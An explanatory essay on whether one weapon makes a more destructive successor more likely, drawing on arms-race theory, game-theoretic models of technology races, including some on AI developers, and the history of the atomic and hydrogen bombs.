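# Does inventing one weapon make the discovery of more destructive weapons more likely?

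## What does it mean for one weapon to make a worse one more likely?

A successor weapon is a later weapon that is more destructive than an earlier one, on some stated measure such as the energy it releases or the number of people it can kill. Machine guns followed rifles, and hydrogen bombs followed atomic bombs within a decade. For more than a century, inventors, scientists and political theorists have argued that inventing one weapon raises the chance of discovering a more destructive one, because it gives states a reason to look for one and often some of the tools and organisations for finding it. A sceptic can answer that science advances anyway, and that successor weapons would appear even if earlier weapons had no influence on later ones.

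### Origins of the claim

Nineteenth-century arms inventors often held the more hopeful view that a terrible enough weapon would make war smaller or stop it altogether. Richard Gatling patented a hand-cranked gun with six revolving barrels in 1862, during the American Civil War. *Doctor Gatling And His Gun* (American Heritage, 2026) quotes part of an 1877 letter in which he explained his motives. Gatling had watched troops leave Indianapolis and had seen the sick and the dead come back. Most of the dead had died of illness and exposure. He reasoned that if a machine let one man do the fighting of a hundred, armies could be smaller and fewer soldiers would fall ill.

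Alfred Nobel, the inventor of dynamite, hoped that more destructive weapons would end war. *Alfred Bernhard Nobel and the Peace Prize* (Peter Nobel, 2001) repeats a remark that Alfred reportedly made in 1892 to the Austrian pacifist Bertha von Suttner: "My factories may put an end to war sooner than your congresses." He supposed that civilised nations would recoil and send their troops home once two army corps could annihilate each other in a second. He acted on this belief by funding peace campaigning, developing a powerful, nearly smokeless gunpowder and buying a Swedish gun factory. The same idea appeared in popular fiction. *Urges to violence* (Robert Latiff, 2022) draws on H. Bruce Franklin's account of an American faith in superweapons, and cites an 1898 novel whose hero wants to secure peace by amassing more destructive power than anyone would dare to question.

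The electrical engineer Nikola Tesla had also long believed that more destructive weapons would end war, but by 1900 he had changed his mind. In *The Problem Of Increasing Human Energy*, he called the belief a profound mistake, because every new weapon draws in fresh talent and effort and so "only gives a fresh impetus to further development". His one historical example was gunpowder. Someone who saw it make a knight's armour ridiculous might have concluded that war was finished, yet Tesla thought it had been a powerful incentive to more war. This is an early and unusually plain statement of the claim, but Tesla hardly tested it, and his own remedy was another weapon. He had built a radio-controlled boat, and he hoped that machines would one day fight each other while the nations watched.

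Half a century later, the argument had moved to nuclear weapons. Albert Einstein wrote *Arms Can Bring No Security* (1950) just after President Truman announced that the United States would pursue a hydrogen bomb. Einstein was struck by the apparent compulsion in the arms race: "Every step appears as the unavoidable consequence of the preceding one." He thought the steps only appeared unavoidable because governments habitually judged every act by its value in a future war, and that they could give up this habit.

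Samuel Huntington's *Arms Races* (1958) draws a distinction needed to understand the claim, between quantitative and qualitative arms races. In a quantitative race, states build up more of the weapons they already have. France and Germany did this with soldiers before 1914; a German army bill of 1880, for instance, added 25,000 men and cited the growth of neighbouring armies. In a qualitative race, states compete to introduce new kinds of weapon. Huntington compared the quantitative race to a marathon and the qualitative race to a series of hundred-yard dashes, each from a new starting line.

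A new type of ship gives rival navies a fresh start, which drives the process. The navy that is behind has the most to gain, because the leader's existing fleet then counts for less. The leader can foresee this, so it has a reason to build the new type first. Britain did so with the *Dreadnought*, a battleship armed entirely with big guns, although this devalued its own fleet. Britain had 63 of the older battleships to Germany's 26, but in 1908 its lead in authorised Dreadnoughts was only twelve to nine. Huntington saw the same logic in the American decision to build the hydrogen bomb, and concluded that in an arms race "what is technically possible tends to become politically necessary".

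That maxim rests mainly on two decisions in which the government went ahead, which is weak evidence for a general rule. Huntington's qualitative race also differs somewhat from a race towards destruction, since the main difference between an ironclad and a wooden warship was that the ironclad was harder to sink. He did not find such races especially alarming, because he expected rapid innovation to keep cancelling the leader's advantage, which would keep rivals roughly equal and make war less likely. So a person can accept that new weapons lead to newer ones without sharing Einstein's dread.

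### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares human creativity to pulling balls out of a giant urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. A black ball, which nobody has drawn yet, would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom counts nuclear weapons as grey because a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. He argues that if there had been a way to set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery, civilisation might not have survived its discovery.

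The hypothesis in the title is that the urn holds at least one black ball. More exactly, if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world acquires far stronger policing and global governance than it has now. Bostrom defines devastation as harm at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output lasting over a decade. He regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also does not claim that civilisation is doomed if it is true.

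He also does not claim that one weapon leads to a worse one, which is a logically separate idea. If the urn contains a black ball and people keep drawing, they will eventually draw it even if no draw affects any other. And each weapon could hasten the next even if the urn contained no black ball.

The urn is still a good device for stating the question exactly. Let A be the arrival of some weapon in a given period, and B the arrival of a more destructive one in the same period or soon after. If the draws are independent, B is equally probable with or without A:

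P(B | A) = P(B | not A)

where P(B | A) means the probability of B given that A has happened. The claim about successor weapons implies that the left side is usually larger. It also implies something stronger, namely that if A had not arrived and everything else had stayed the same, B would have been less likely. The period has to be part of the statement. If physics permits a weapon and research never stops, somebody may be certain to find it in the end, and an earlier weapon can then change only the date. The date can matter a great deal, as Bostrom points out, because a defence may or may not exist by then.

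Bostrom doubts that the draws are independent. He suggests that "strings or elastic bands" connect some balls, so that pulling out one drags others along. He also makes the urn long and narrow, because some technologies have to come out before anyone can reach others; a society is unlikely to use both jet planes and flint axes. He replaces the single careful hand with a crowd of prospectors grabbing for gold and glory. With these changes, a weapon can influence later discoveries in two ways. It can be technically connected to its successor, or it can change what people look for and how hard they try.

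In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Michael Nielsen (2023) addresses the second point. He argues that people seldom discover dangerous weapons by chance, but rather by understanding something well enough to search in the right place. He notes that the Hiroshima bomb would have seemed absurd to anyone ignorant of the physics, and that Admiral William Leahy, speaking as an expert in explosives, predicted that it would never go off. If understanding guides the search, it is hard to believe that discoveries are generally independent of one another. But this does not show that the understanding comes from earlier weapons, since ordinary science can also provide it.

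### Stages and measures

"More likely" can refer to a weapon's invention, development or deployment. A weapon is invented when somebody works out how it could function, developed when the idea becomes a device that works reliably, and deployed when armed forces have it in useful numbers. The gaps between these stages can be long. In 1893 Gatling drove his gun with an electric motor and reached 3,000 rounds a minute, but the army did not adopt it. American Heritage dates the principle's return to 1956, in an aircraft gun named the Vulcan. Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, the first bomb exploded in 1945, and the American and Soviet stockpiles peaked in 1986 at about 70,000 warheads.

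An earlier weapon may affect only one stage of a later weapon's development. Rivalry can lead a government to fund a factory, for example, but it cannot make the physics easier. Several navies had been considering an all-big-gun ship like the *Dreadnought* since 1903, and the United States had authorised two comparable vessels by March 1905. British fear of falling behind is therefore a much better explanation of who built the ship first than of where the idea came from.

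The answer also depends on what "worse" means. One measure is yield, the energy of an explosion expressed as the weight of TNT that would release as much. The largest increases in yield in history came from nuclear weapons. An American hydrogen bomb test in 1954 released 15 megatons (15 million tons of TNT), about a thousand times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. A bomb that much more powerful destroys only about a hundred times the area, because the radius of blast damage grows roughly with the cube root of yield and so increases about tenfold.

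Ranking weapons by deaths so far gives yet another order. George Chinn, who wrote a history of the machine gun for the US Navy, attributed more than eight million deaths just to guns that used Hiram Maxim's recoil mechanism, according to American Heritage. The figure is probably too high, since Chinn also blamed machine guns for 92 percent of casualties in the First World War, and most historians attribute more of them to artillery. But even a tenth of it would exceed the toll of the two atomic bombs dropped in 1945. The atomic bomb is therefore plainly worse than the machine gun when measured by the deaths it could cause, but not by the deaths it has caused so far.

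A weapon can also be worse because it kills more people for the same cost, even if it is no more powerful than earlier ones. Nielsen estimates that the B83, a modern American hydrogen bomb, cost about $8,000 per kiloton (the energy of a thousand tons of TNT) in 2023 dollars, including development and testing. He estimates that the same amount of energy would cost more as electricity. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars.

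Finally, a weapon can be worse because fewer people are needed to do the harm. Gatling designed his gun to reduce that number, which makes it a successor weapon on this measure, and in 1879 a single one killed 473 Zulus in a few minutes. The atomic bomb requires more people, because it takes a state to make one, and no other group is known to have had one. Bostrom uses a hypothetical to show how ease and scale trade off. Suppose that five semi-skilled people could build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons in a year. Most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could instead release a biological agent capable of killing billions after a year's work, civilisation would probably not last long. A ranking of weapons by energy would miss this agent, because it has no explosive yield.

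### How one weapon could change the odds

Four mechanisms could raise the chance of a successor.

- A technical stepping stone is a weapon that supplies a part, a material or knowledge without which nobody could build the next one. A hydrogen bomb, for example, needs an atomic bomb to set it off.
- A rival's reaction is a search for something better by the state that now feels threatened. Armies on the Western Front dug in against machine guns, and both sides then turned to poison gas, tanks and bombing from aircraft to break the stalemate.
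- Institutions left behind are the laboratories, firms and budgets that outlast the project they were set up for. Alfred Nobel thought it a pity to waste the opportunities for experiment that his gun factory offered, and Latiff counts more than 700 lobbyists working for the American defence industry in 2018.
- Proof of possibility tells others that a search will succeed, even if they learn nothing about the method. Nielsen recalls that the bomb designer Ted Taylor once told an interviewer that a crude nuclear bomb could be very simple, while withholding key details, and that a physicist who read the interview then worked out a design.

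At least three mechanisms could lower it.

- Substitution occurs when having one weapon reduces a state's interest in another. For much of the nineteenth century the British navy, which led in existing ships, had a rule of never introducing a type that would make them obsolete, though it was ready to copy one quickly if a rival did.
- Saturation sets in when the weapons a state already has can do everything it wants done. Huntington describes American air policy in 1956 as aiming at a fixed "sufficiency", enough to devastate the Soviet Union, whatever the size of the Soviet air force.
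- Revulsion is the reaction of people who have seen or imagined a weapon in use and try to stop the next one, as some delegates did at the Hague peace conference of 1899. Many Manhattan Project scientists came to favour international control of atomic energy after the war, but by then they had little say.

One weapon can have several of these effects at once. A large arsenal may satisfy the state that owns it but frighten a neighbouring state into starting a new programme. Whether the arsenal makes a worse weapon more likely overall depends on which effect is larger, and we can't tell that from the list alone.

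### Why sequence is not causation

Even if worse weapons usually followed bad ones, this would not show that the earlier weapons caused the later ones. Both may be separate results of a common cause, most obviously general scientific progress.

Two weapons can tend to arrive in the same decades even if neither leads to the other, so the pattern can be misleading. Suppose each decade of science is equally likely to be fast or slow. Weapon A and the worse weapon B are both more likely to arrive in a fast decade, but neither affects whether the other arrives.

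| | Fast decade | Slow decade |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that A arrives | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Chance that B arrives | 0.4 | 0.1 |

In 100 such decades, 50 fast and 50 slow, weapon A arrives in 40 of the fast ones and 10 of the slow ones. B arrives in 17 of the 50 decades with A (34 percent), 16 of them fast and one slow. The 50 decades without A consist of 10 fast and 40 slow ones, and B arrives in four of each, a rate of 16 percent. Banning A would not affect B, which would still arrive in 25 of the 100 decades, because A's arrival is only a sign that the decade is fast. But a historian who looked only at the rates of 34 and 16 percent would find B more than twice as common in decades with A, and might well recommend a ban.

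The historian can avoid this error by comparing fast decades only with other fast decades, and slow decades only with other slow ones. B arrives in 40 percent of fast decades and 10 percent of slow ones, whether or not A has come. If A helped to bring B about, B would arrive more often after A within each group.

Real history has something like this shared background. Huntington observes that before the First World War, private firms developed most weapons and sold them to any state that would pay, so the great powers shared much of their knowledge and had similar weapons. Even after governments moved the work into secret laboratories, rivals tended to reach the same results at about the same time. He attributed this to the logic of science, in which separate groups working on the same problem are likely to find the same answer. But the groups were often working on the same problem because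 their governments were racing each other, so shared knowledge and reaction to a rival can both contribute in a single case.

Historians can't observe the 1940s without the atomic bomb, and there are too few comparable decades to divide clearly into periods of fast and slow weapons development. They therefore have to rely largely on more direct evidence, such as whether the builders of a later weapon used parts or knowledge from the earlier one, and whether the officials who funded it were responding to a rival. This evidence can also reveal effects that a count of new weapons would miss. If a weapon makes its successor easier to build but also leaves its owner content with what it has, the two effects may cancel out, and a historian who only counted new weapons would wrongly conclude that the earlier one had made no difference.

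## When does a rival's breakthrough make a state spend more on new weapons?

Before the Second World War, the major powers spent on average less than 1 percent of their military budgets on research and development. The share has since risen to between 11 and 13 percent, according to *Military Technology Races* (Koubi 1999). In the early 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union accounted for about half of the world's military spending but about 80 percent of its military research. Koubi attributes this to the effect a new weapon can have on the balance of power. Her example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, an American programme to shoot down incoming missiles, which might have made Soviet nuclear weapons much less valuable if it had worked.

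If states do research partly because they fear falling behind, a breakthrough by one should change how hard its rival tries. The rival might work harder to catch up, or it might decide that it has lost and save its money. Koubi built a mathematical model to find out when a breakthrough speeds up a race.

### Koubi's model

In the model, two states try to build the same new weapon. Development has three stages, so one state can make a breakthrough and take the lead before finishing the weapon. Each state chooses how much effort, p, to put into research. More effort raises its chance of success but does not guarantee it. The cost of this effort, c(p), rises more and more steeply as p increases.

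What a state gains or loses depends on where it stands:

- K is the gain to a state that is the only one to have the weapon.
- W is the value to each state once both have it.
- R1 and R2 are losses that a state suffers while it is behind, at different points in the race.

The value of a position is what it brings now, minus the cost of research, plus the value of the positions that could come next, each weighted by its probability. A state picks the effort that makes this total as large as possible, given what it expects its rival to do. In symbols, a value function of this kind has the form

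V(s) = max over p of [ b(s) − c(p) + δ E V(s′) ]

Here s is the current position (how far each state has got), and s′ is the next one. The gain or loss at the current position is b(s), such as K, W or −R1. E is the average over everything that might happen next, and it depends on both states' efforts. The number δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the state gives to the future.

Koubi's benchmark case uses the cost function c(p) = 4p³, so doubling the effort multiplies its cost by eight. A state keeps adding effort until a little more would cost as much as the better chance of success is worth. This marginal cost is 12p² per unit of effort, so we can infer from each state's effort how much it must value its next success. The last column of the table shows these values.

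| Position | Effort (p) | Cost (4p³) | Value of the next success (12p²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both states at the start | 0.34 | 0.16 | 1.4 |
| Leader after a breakthrough | 0.48 | 0.44 | 2.8 |
| Laggard after a breakthrough | 0.62 | 0.95 | 4.6 |

When one state makes a breakthrough, both states spend more, and their combined spending more than quadruples. The state that is behind spends over twice as much as the leader because success is worth more to it. Catching up would end its losses and its rival's sole possession of the weapon. The leader already has part of what it wanted, but it also spends more because its rival is trying so hard to overtake it.

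### When the laggard gives up

Firms racing for a patent often behave differently. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) trace the idea of the discouraged laggard to economic models of the 1980s, in which competitors watch each other's progress. In the simplest version, the winner takes the whole prize and the firm that comes second gets nothing for its research spending. A firm that has fallen far behind therefore does best to quit, and the leader can then slow down.

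A beaten firm can move on to another product, but a state that quits an arms race still has to live with an armed rival. It goes on suffering the losses of being behind, and it gives up W, which it could have had by finishing second. This difference in payoffs can lead a state that has fallen behind to spend more, where a firm in the same position might give up.

Even so, Koubi's earlier work shows that the result is not a general law. In *Interstate Military Technological Races and Arms Control Agreements*, Koubi (1998) found that the leader outspends the laggard, that states spend more when they are level, and that both try harder when the laggard catches up. On those assumptions, a breakthrough that opened a wide gap could make both states spend less. She also found that a treaty limiting research is possible only early in a race, before any major breakthrough. If this is right, a breakthrough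 matters even when it doesn't raise spending, because it removes the best chance to stop the race.

In the 1999 model, a race can also slow down or never begin, for example when W is zero or negative and both states have full foresight. Each state then expects its gain from sole possession to last only until the rival catches up, followed by a lasting position that is worth nothing to it, or worse. Very high research costs have a similar effect. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) looks for conditions under which self-interest favours a moratorium for states racing towards superintelligent AI.

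A race can also slow if the leader can strike first. The laggard then gains little from extra research, since the leader may attack before it pays off. The same logic appears in a model of ordinary arms building in *Arming and Arms Races* (Fearon 2011), where two states decide in each period whether to build another unit of arms and whether to attack. Suppose an attacker wins if it has at least one and a half times as many arms as the defender. If the attacker has six units and the defender has three, the defender would still lose after building a fourth, so neither state builds and the stronger one attacks.

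With five units against four, the weaker state still has time to respond. The stronger state could win if it built one more unit and its rival built none. Suppose, for illustration, that a unit costs a fifth of what a state receives in each period, conquest would raise the winner's income by half, and δ is 0.9. Under Fearon's formulas, the weaker state then builds with a probability of about 96 percent, and the stronger with a probability of about 0.2 percent. The weaker state does nearly all the building, as in Koubi's benchmark, although Fearon's states are only adding more of the same arms.

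*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models competition over powerful AI. In the model, a state may start a preventive war if it fears that its rival is about to gain a decisive advantage. A rival's coming breakthrough therefore does not always lead a state to do more research, because the state may attack instead.

### Sputnik and the missile gap

Koubi tested her model on the American and Soviet race to build intercontinental ballistic missiles and on the rivalry between India and Pakistan. The Soviet Union made a breakthrough in the missile race in October 1957, when it used a version of its new long-range missile to put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. The United States sped up its own satellite programme and launched a satellite within four months. It also tested an intercontinental missile in 1958 and had produced more than 1,000 by 1965.

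American officials were reacting partly to a Soviet lead that did not exist. The month Sputnik launched, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and might have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959. By 1961, when the Americans learned that this "missile gap" was imaginary, they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four, according to *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023).

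Koubi's model allows for this mistake because a state chooses its effort according to where it thinks it stands. A false belief that a rival has made a breakthrough can therefore lead to the same spending as a real breakthrough. *A mathematical model of arm races* (2025) uses separate quantities for each competitor's true and estimated strength. Such an error contributed to the development of the atomic bomb. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. But they also cite Daniel Ellsberg, a former American nuclear planner, who noted that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks even after it was clear that Germany would lose.

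The missile race supports Koubi's model only moderately. The United States thought it was behind and made a great effort, as the benchmark predicts. The Soviet Union, the supposed leader, built very few missiles, but its first missile was bulky and slow to fuel, which was reason enough not to build many. The United States could test a missile so soon after Sputnik only because it had been working on one for years. Building the thousand missiles that followed was mostly production, whereas the model is about research. American laboratories, contractors and armed services also stood to gain from the alarm, so the Soviet breakthrough is not the only possible explanation for the spending.

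American nuclear weapons alarmed China, Chinese weapons alarmed India, and Indian weapons alarmed Pakistan. The three Asian states tested in that order. China exploded its first nuclear device in 1964 and India in 1974, and Pakistan tested in May 1998, within weeks of a new series of Indian tests. But Pakistan had decided to seek a bomb in 1972, after losing a war to India and before India had tested a bomb. Defeat in a conventional war may have mattered as much as a rival's technology.

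It is also hard to learn much from two rivalries in which both sides are known to have raced. Finding out how often a breakthrough sets off a race would require counting the breakthroughs that rivals ignored. Aggregate spending can't settle the matter either. Koubi notes that American spending on military research doubled in real terms between 1981 and 1987, from about $21 billion to $42 billion, while the whole defence budget grew by 38 percent. This shows a strong preference for new technology over more of the old, but not whether the United States was worried about being behind or trying to extend a lead.

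### What rivals know about each other

Emery-Xu and colleagues ask a different question about the same kind of race. In their model, each state has a fixed research capability and decides how much of it to give up for safety. Giving up less improves the state's chance of winning, but makes it more likely that the new technology will cause a disaster for everyone. Their historical example is the physicist Edward Teller's fear that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

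A state with capability x that chooses safety s, between 0 and 1, has a performance of k = x − s. The chance that state 1 wins is

e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

where m is the decisiveness of the race, or how much a small lead counts. If state 1 is ahead in performance by 0.1, it wins 52 percent of the time when m is 1 and 73 percent of the time when m is 10. The winner then puts the technology to use, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. A state gets 1 if it wins and succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − η if its rival wins and succeeds. The number η measures enmity, or how much a state minds losing.

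The equations simplify when both states know each other's capability and the race is so decisive that the better performer always wins. A leader ahead by Δ then chooses a safety level of Δ/η, up to a maximum of 1. With η at 0.9 and a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety level is a third, so the chance of disaster is two in three. The laggard's safety level is about 0.03, and the difference of 0.3 uses up the leader's whole lead. With η at 0.3, the same lead would allow the leader to be completely safe.

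Knowledge of a rival can therefore make a race safer or more dangerous. States have less reason to compete when they discover a wide gap between them, but they cut corners on safety when they discover they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is more dangerous than secrecy only in highly decisive races. In the example they plot, which assumes strong enmity, public knowledge becomes the more dangerous of the two when decisiveness, m, reaches about 6. They expect decisiveness to be low at the start of research and to rise as the technical problems become clear. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the American and British governments could forecast how long the work would take, and by 1944 the Manhattan Project was costing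 0.4 percent of American GDP.

They illustrate the effects of information with four cases, sorted by how much risk the state behind took.

| | Small gap with the leader | Large gap with the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities secret | Low risk: South Africa's nuclear programme | High risk: the missile race |
| Capabilities public | High risk: the space race | Low risk: the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |

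South Africa shows why Koubi's argument depends on rivals knowing about a breakthrough. It had assembled six nuclear weapons by 1990 but kept the programme hidden, and no rival is known to have started one in response. Most states know they are far behind in nuclear weapons and have stayed out of the race under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, receiving help with civilian nuclear technology in return. They look more like the discouraged firm than Koubi's laggard, though the treaty's rewards and penalties make it hard to say how much of their restraint is due to the gap alone.

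The other two cases are less convincing. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik with a version of its long-range missile, so nearly the same technology appears in the table twice, once as a small public gap and once as a large secret one. Emery-Xu and colleagues also suggest that the United States might not have built up so fast if the Soviet leaders had backed up their claims, but the Soviet leaders could not have done so because they did not have the lead they claimed. The model is better at explaining how carefully states race than whether they race at all. It assumes that states have already decided to enter, and Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that most states have never had a nuclear weapons programme.

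### New kinds of weapon or more of the same

A state that fears a rival's breakthrough can also respond by building more of the weapons it already has. Scholars have long disagreed about whether a race in numbers or a race in quality is more likely to lead to war. Huntington thought that qualitative races were safer. In *Can Arms Races Lead to the Outbreak of War?*, Intriligator and Brito (1984) modelled a missile war between two nuclear states and found that a qualitative race can make crises less stable, while the build-up of American and Soviet missiles in the 1960s and 1970s had made war less likely and provided "insurance against qualitative improvements in weapons".

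A larger arsenal can make a rival's breakthrough less dangerous. Suppose a state can deter a surprise attack only if at least 200 of its missiles would survive. It has 1,000, and an attack would destroy half of them, leaving 500. Its rival then invents a guidance system that raises the share destroyed to 90 percent. Only 100 missiles would now survive, so in a crisis the rival might be tempted to strike, and the threatened state might feel that it had to fire first. If the state had owned 3,000 missiles, 300 would have survived even with 90 percent destroyed, which is still enough to deter an attack.

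Mayer (1986), in *Arms Races and War Initiation*, showed how much such results depend on assumptions about when a state would launch a nuclear attack and what the war would be like. In most of the alternative models he tried, arms races were unlikely to produce a stable peace. He agreed that near-complete disarmament could be dangerous if security depends on the ability to retaliate, but found that reducing arsenals to moderate levels would not make war more likely.

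The historical record gives Huntington a little support. A 1987 reprint of his essay includes an editor's table that labels each of his thirteen arms races as qualitative, quantitative or both. Twelve had ended by then. Four of the six purely quantitative races ended in war, but only one of the six with a qualitative element did. However, these five races ended in just two wars, the two world wars. The table also counts the naval race between Britain and Germany as having petered out in 1912, two years before those countries went to war.

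The possibility of insurance matters more to the question of successor weapons than who was right about war, because a state that insures itself can react strongly to a rival's new technology without seeking new technology of its own. Much of the American response to the imagined missile gap took this form.

### From the same weapon to a worse one

Koubi's model explains why two states might race for the same weapon. When the state that is behind succeeds, a second state has that weapon, but the race hasn't produced a more destructive one. In the chain of nuclear states from the United States to Pakistan, each new one added to the number of countries that could destroy a city, but China, India and Pakistan did not produce anything more destructive than the United States already had.

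To explain how this could lead to a worse weapon, we have to add a second race to the model. Once both states have the first weapon, neither has an advantage, and each may look for one in the next invention. The final value W would then become W + δN, where N is what a state expects to gain or lose from the next race. If both states foresee that the next race will be ruinous, N is negative, and W + δN may be negative too. By Koubi's condition, farsighted states would then not start the first race. States that don't look so far ahead would start it, and could then end up in the second because neither dares to let the other win alone.

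Recent work replaces the fixed finish line with a technology that can always be developed further and becomes more dangerous as it advances. *Racing to Ruin* models two competing firms, with AI developers as the motivating case, and suggests that the model may also apply to states. Each firm earns more as its own technology advances and less as its rival's does. The risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits rises as the more advanced firm's technology improves. Roughly, a firm continues only as long as the percentage gain in profit from a little more development exceeds the added risk of disaster. For example, it continues if another year of development would raise its profits by 6 percent and carry a 4 percent risk of disaster.

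In this model, competition does not always push the technology further. A firm with no competitor would advance until the risk became too high. Fudenberg and Koh prove that two firms that can see each other perfectly never stop before that point, and that they stop exactly there if a rival's progress leaves the percentage gain from one's own progress unchanged. But if each firm learns only after a long delay that the other has stopped, both may race for ever, and disaster is then certain.

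A second model, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), lets firms pause and restart while safety research advances at a steady rate. The main type of equilibrium studied in the paper is one where firms respond only to the current state of the race. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium of this type. When the risk is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can hold back together. In between, both outcomes are possible, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects of the other. Even when the firms hold back, the one that is behind races to catch up while the leader eventually waits. The laggard also tries harder than the leader in Koubi's benchmark, but here it does so because only the leader's technology adds to the danger, so the laggard can catch up without making a disaster more likely. Hidden progress makes restraint harder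 here too, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

These models come closer to the claim about successor weapons, but they assume that anyone who keeps working can always reach a more dangerous technology. That is the hardest part of the claim to establish for real weapons. A real state can spend heavily on research and find that nothing more destructive is physically possible, or that the next weapon requires knowledge that the last one did not supply. Greater effort makes a successor more likely only if one is possible and the research is aimed at it.

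The effort may or may not go into more destructive weapons, because K rewards any form of advantage. The Strategic Defense Initiative, Koubi's example of a technology that might have transformed the balance of power, was meant to stop missiles. *When Competition Becomes Contagious* (Seitz and Ji, 2025) describes how missile defences and conventional weapons able to attack nuclear forces can threaten the arsenals of third parties and draw those states into a race. Such a state might respond with a larger bomb, but it might also choose more missiles, better hiding places or a faster way through the defences.

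## Did the atomic bomb lead to the hydrogen bomb?

In September 1941, almost four years before the first atomic bomb test, the physicist Enrico Fermi suggested to Edward Teller that an atomic explosion might be hot enough to start fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Goncharov (1997), who worked on Soviet nuclear weapons, writes in *Milestones in the History of Hydrogen Bomb Construction* that a Japanese scientist, Tokutaro Hagiwara, had put forward a similar idea in a lecture in May 1941.

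The hydrogen bomb is the strongest case for one weapon leading to a more destructive one. It needs an atomic bomb to set it off, it came only seven years after the atomic bomb, and it released up to a thousand times as much energy. But the idea for it came before the first atomic bomb was built, so the atomic bomb can't fully explain its origin.

### Why fusion needs a fission explosion

Atomic nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so they fuse only if they collide extremely fast. For this to happen, the fuel has to be extremely hot. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989), a history of the American debate, puts the temperature for deuterium at hundreds of millions of degrees. In the 1940s, only an exploding atomic bomb could produce temperatures anywhere near this. In *Development of a "Super" Bomb*, a memorandum to President Truman, the US Atomic Energy Commission called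 the atomic bomb, which would ignite the deuterium, a "match" (Lilienthal, 1949).

Deuterium, the fuel for a hydrogen bomb, cost cents per gram, while the material for an atomic bomb cost hundreds of dollars per gram. If a bomb could ignite this fuel, adding more would make a bigger explosion, limited only by what a plane or ship could carry. Designers later explored this limit with the Soviet Tsar Bomba and the American plan for Sundial.

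In June 1945 four leading physicists, including Fermi, told the US government that ordinary high explosives might also set off significant fusion reactions. If they had been right, a hydrogen bomb might not have needed an atomic bomb to set it off, but no known hydrogen bomb works without one.

The hydrogen bomb also depended on the atomic bomb programme for an ingredient. Designers planned to add tritium, a rare form of hydrogen that they had to make in nuclear reactors, so that the fuel would be easier to ignite. The same reactors could make plutonium for atomic bombs, so the two weapons competed for reactor time. Lee DuBridge, a physicist who advised the commission, estimated in December 1949 that each hydrogen bomb would use up material and reactor time that could have gone into eight atomic bombs.

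### Seven years of low priority

In 1942 some of the physicists planning the atomic bomb thought it would be simple to assemble and they could put most of their effort into fusion. The atomic bomb proved harder to assemble than they expected, and by early 1944 they also feared that deuterium would lose heat too quickly to burn. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, gave a low priority to the "Super", as physicists called the fusion weapon. Galison and Bernstein found no sign that any scientist there had moral doubts about the Super during the war. In 1944 Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, recommended that work on it continue in peacetime.

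The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki changed their minds. In September 1945 an advisory panel that included both men opposed building the Super. Arthur Compton, another member, wrote that the panel "should prefer defeat in war" to a victory won through the enormous human disaster the Super would cause.

This opposition lasted little more than a year. Talks on international control of atomic energy failed in late 1946, and by February 1947 Fermi was urging the new Atomic Energy Commission to go ahead. Oppenheimer went along uneasily. Compton also changed his mind and decided that the United States should have the weapon first.

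Even then, scientists did very little work on the Super. Teller later counted three senior physicists who had worked on it between 1947 and 1949, for a total of eleven months. Oppenheimer expected scientists to find out whether it was feasible sometime between 1952 and 1967. In August 1949 even Teller put it last on his list of subjects for a meeting at Los Alamos.

For four years the United States had the atomic bomb, a laboratory of experienced designers and a committed advocate for the hydrogen bomb, but it hardly tried to build one. This was partly due to revulsion, especially in 1945 and 1946. The bigger reason was probably that the country had only about nine atomic bombs in 1946, and making more and better ones was a surer use of scarce people and material than working on a weapon nobody knew how to build.

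### The search for a reply

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and an American plane picked up radioactive debris from it over the North Pacific. The news should not have been a great surprise. As *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (York, 1975) points out, most American atomic scientists had estimated in 1945 that a Soviet bomb would take four or five years, and it came four years and six weeks after the first American test. But many officials had forgotten the estimate or never heard of it, and Los Alamos had based its plans on a Soviet bomb in 1952.

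Most of the proposed responses involved more uranium, more atomic bombs and more ways to deliver them. On 5 October, Lewis Strauss, one of the five atomic energy commissioners, called instead for "a quantum jump", with as much money and talent as the first atomic bomb had required, if necessary. Teller agreed, as did the Berkeley physicists Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez.

Lawrence and Alvarez told Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, that the Soviet Union might already be ahead. They pointed out that it had a leading expert on light elements, and reasoned that a country unable to match the American output of atomic bombs had every incentive to be first with the next weapon. Huntington later made the same argument about navies. Lawrence and Alvarez were only inferring what Soviet leaders would want, and their reasoning could justify an American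 programme whatever the Soviet Union was doing.

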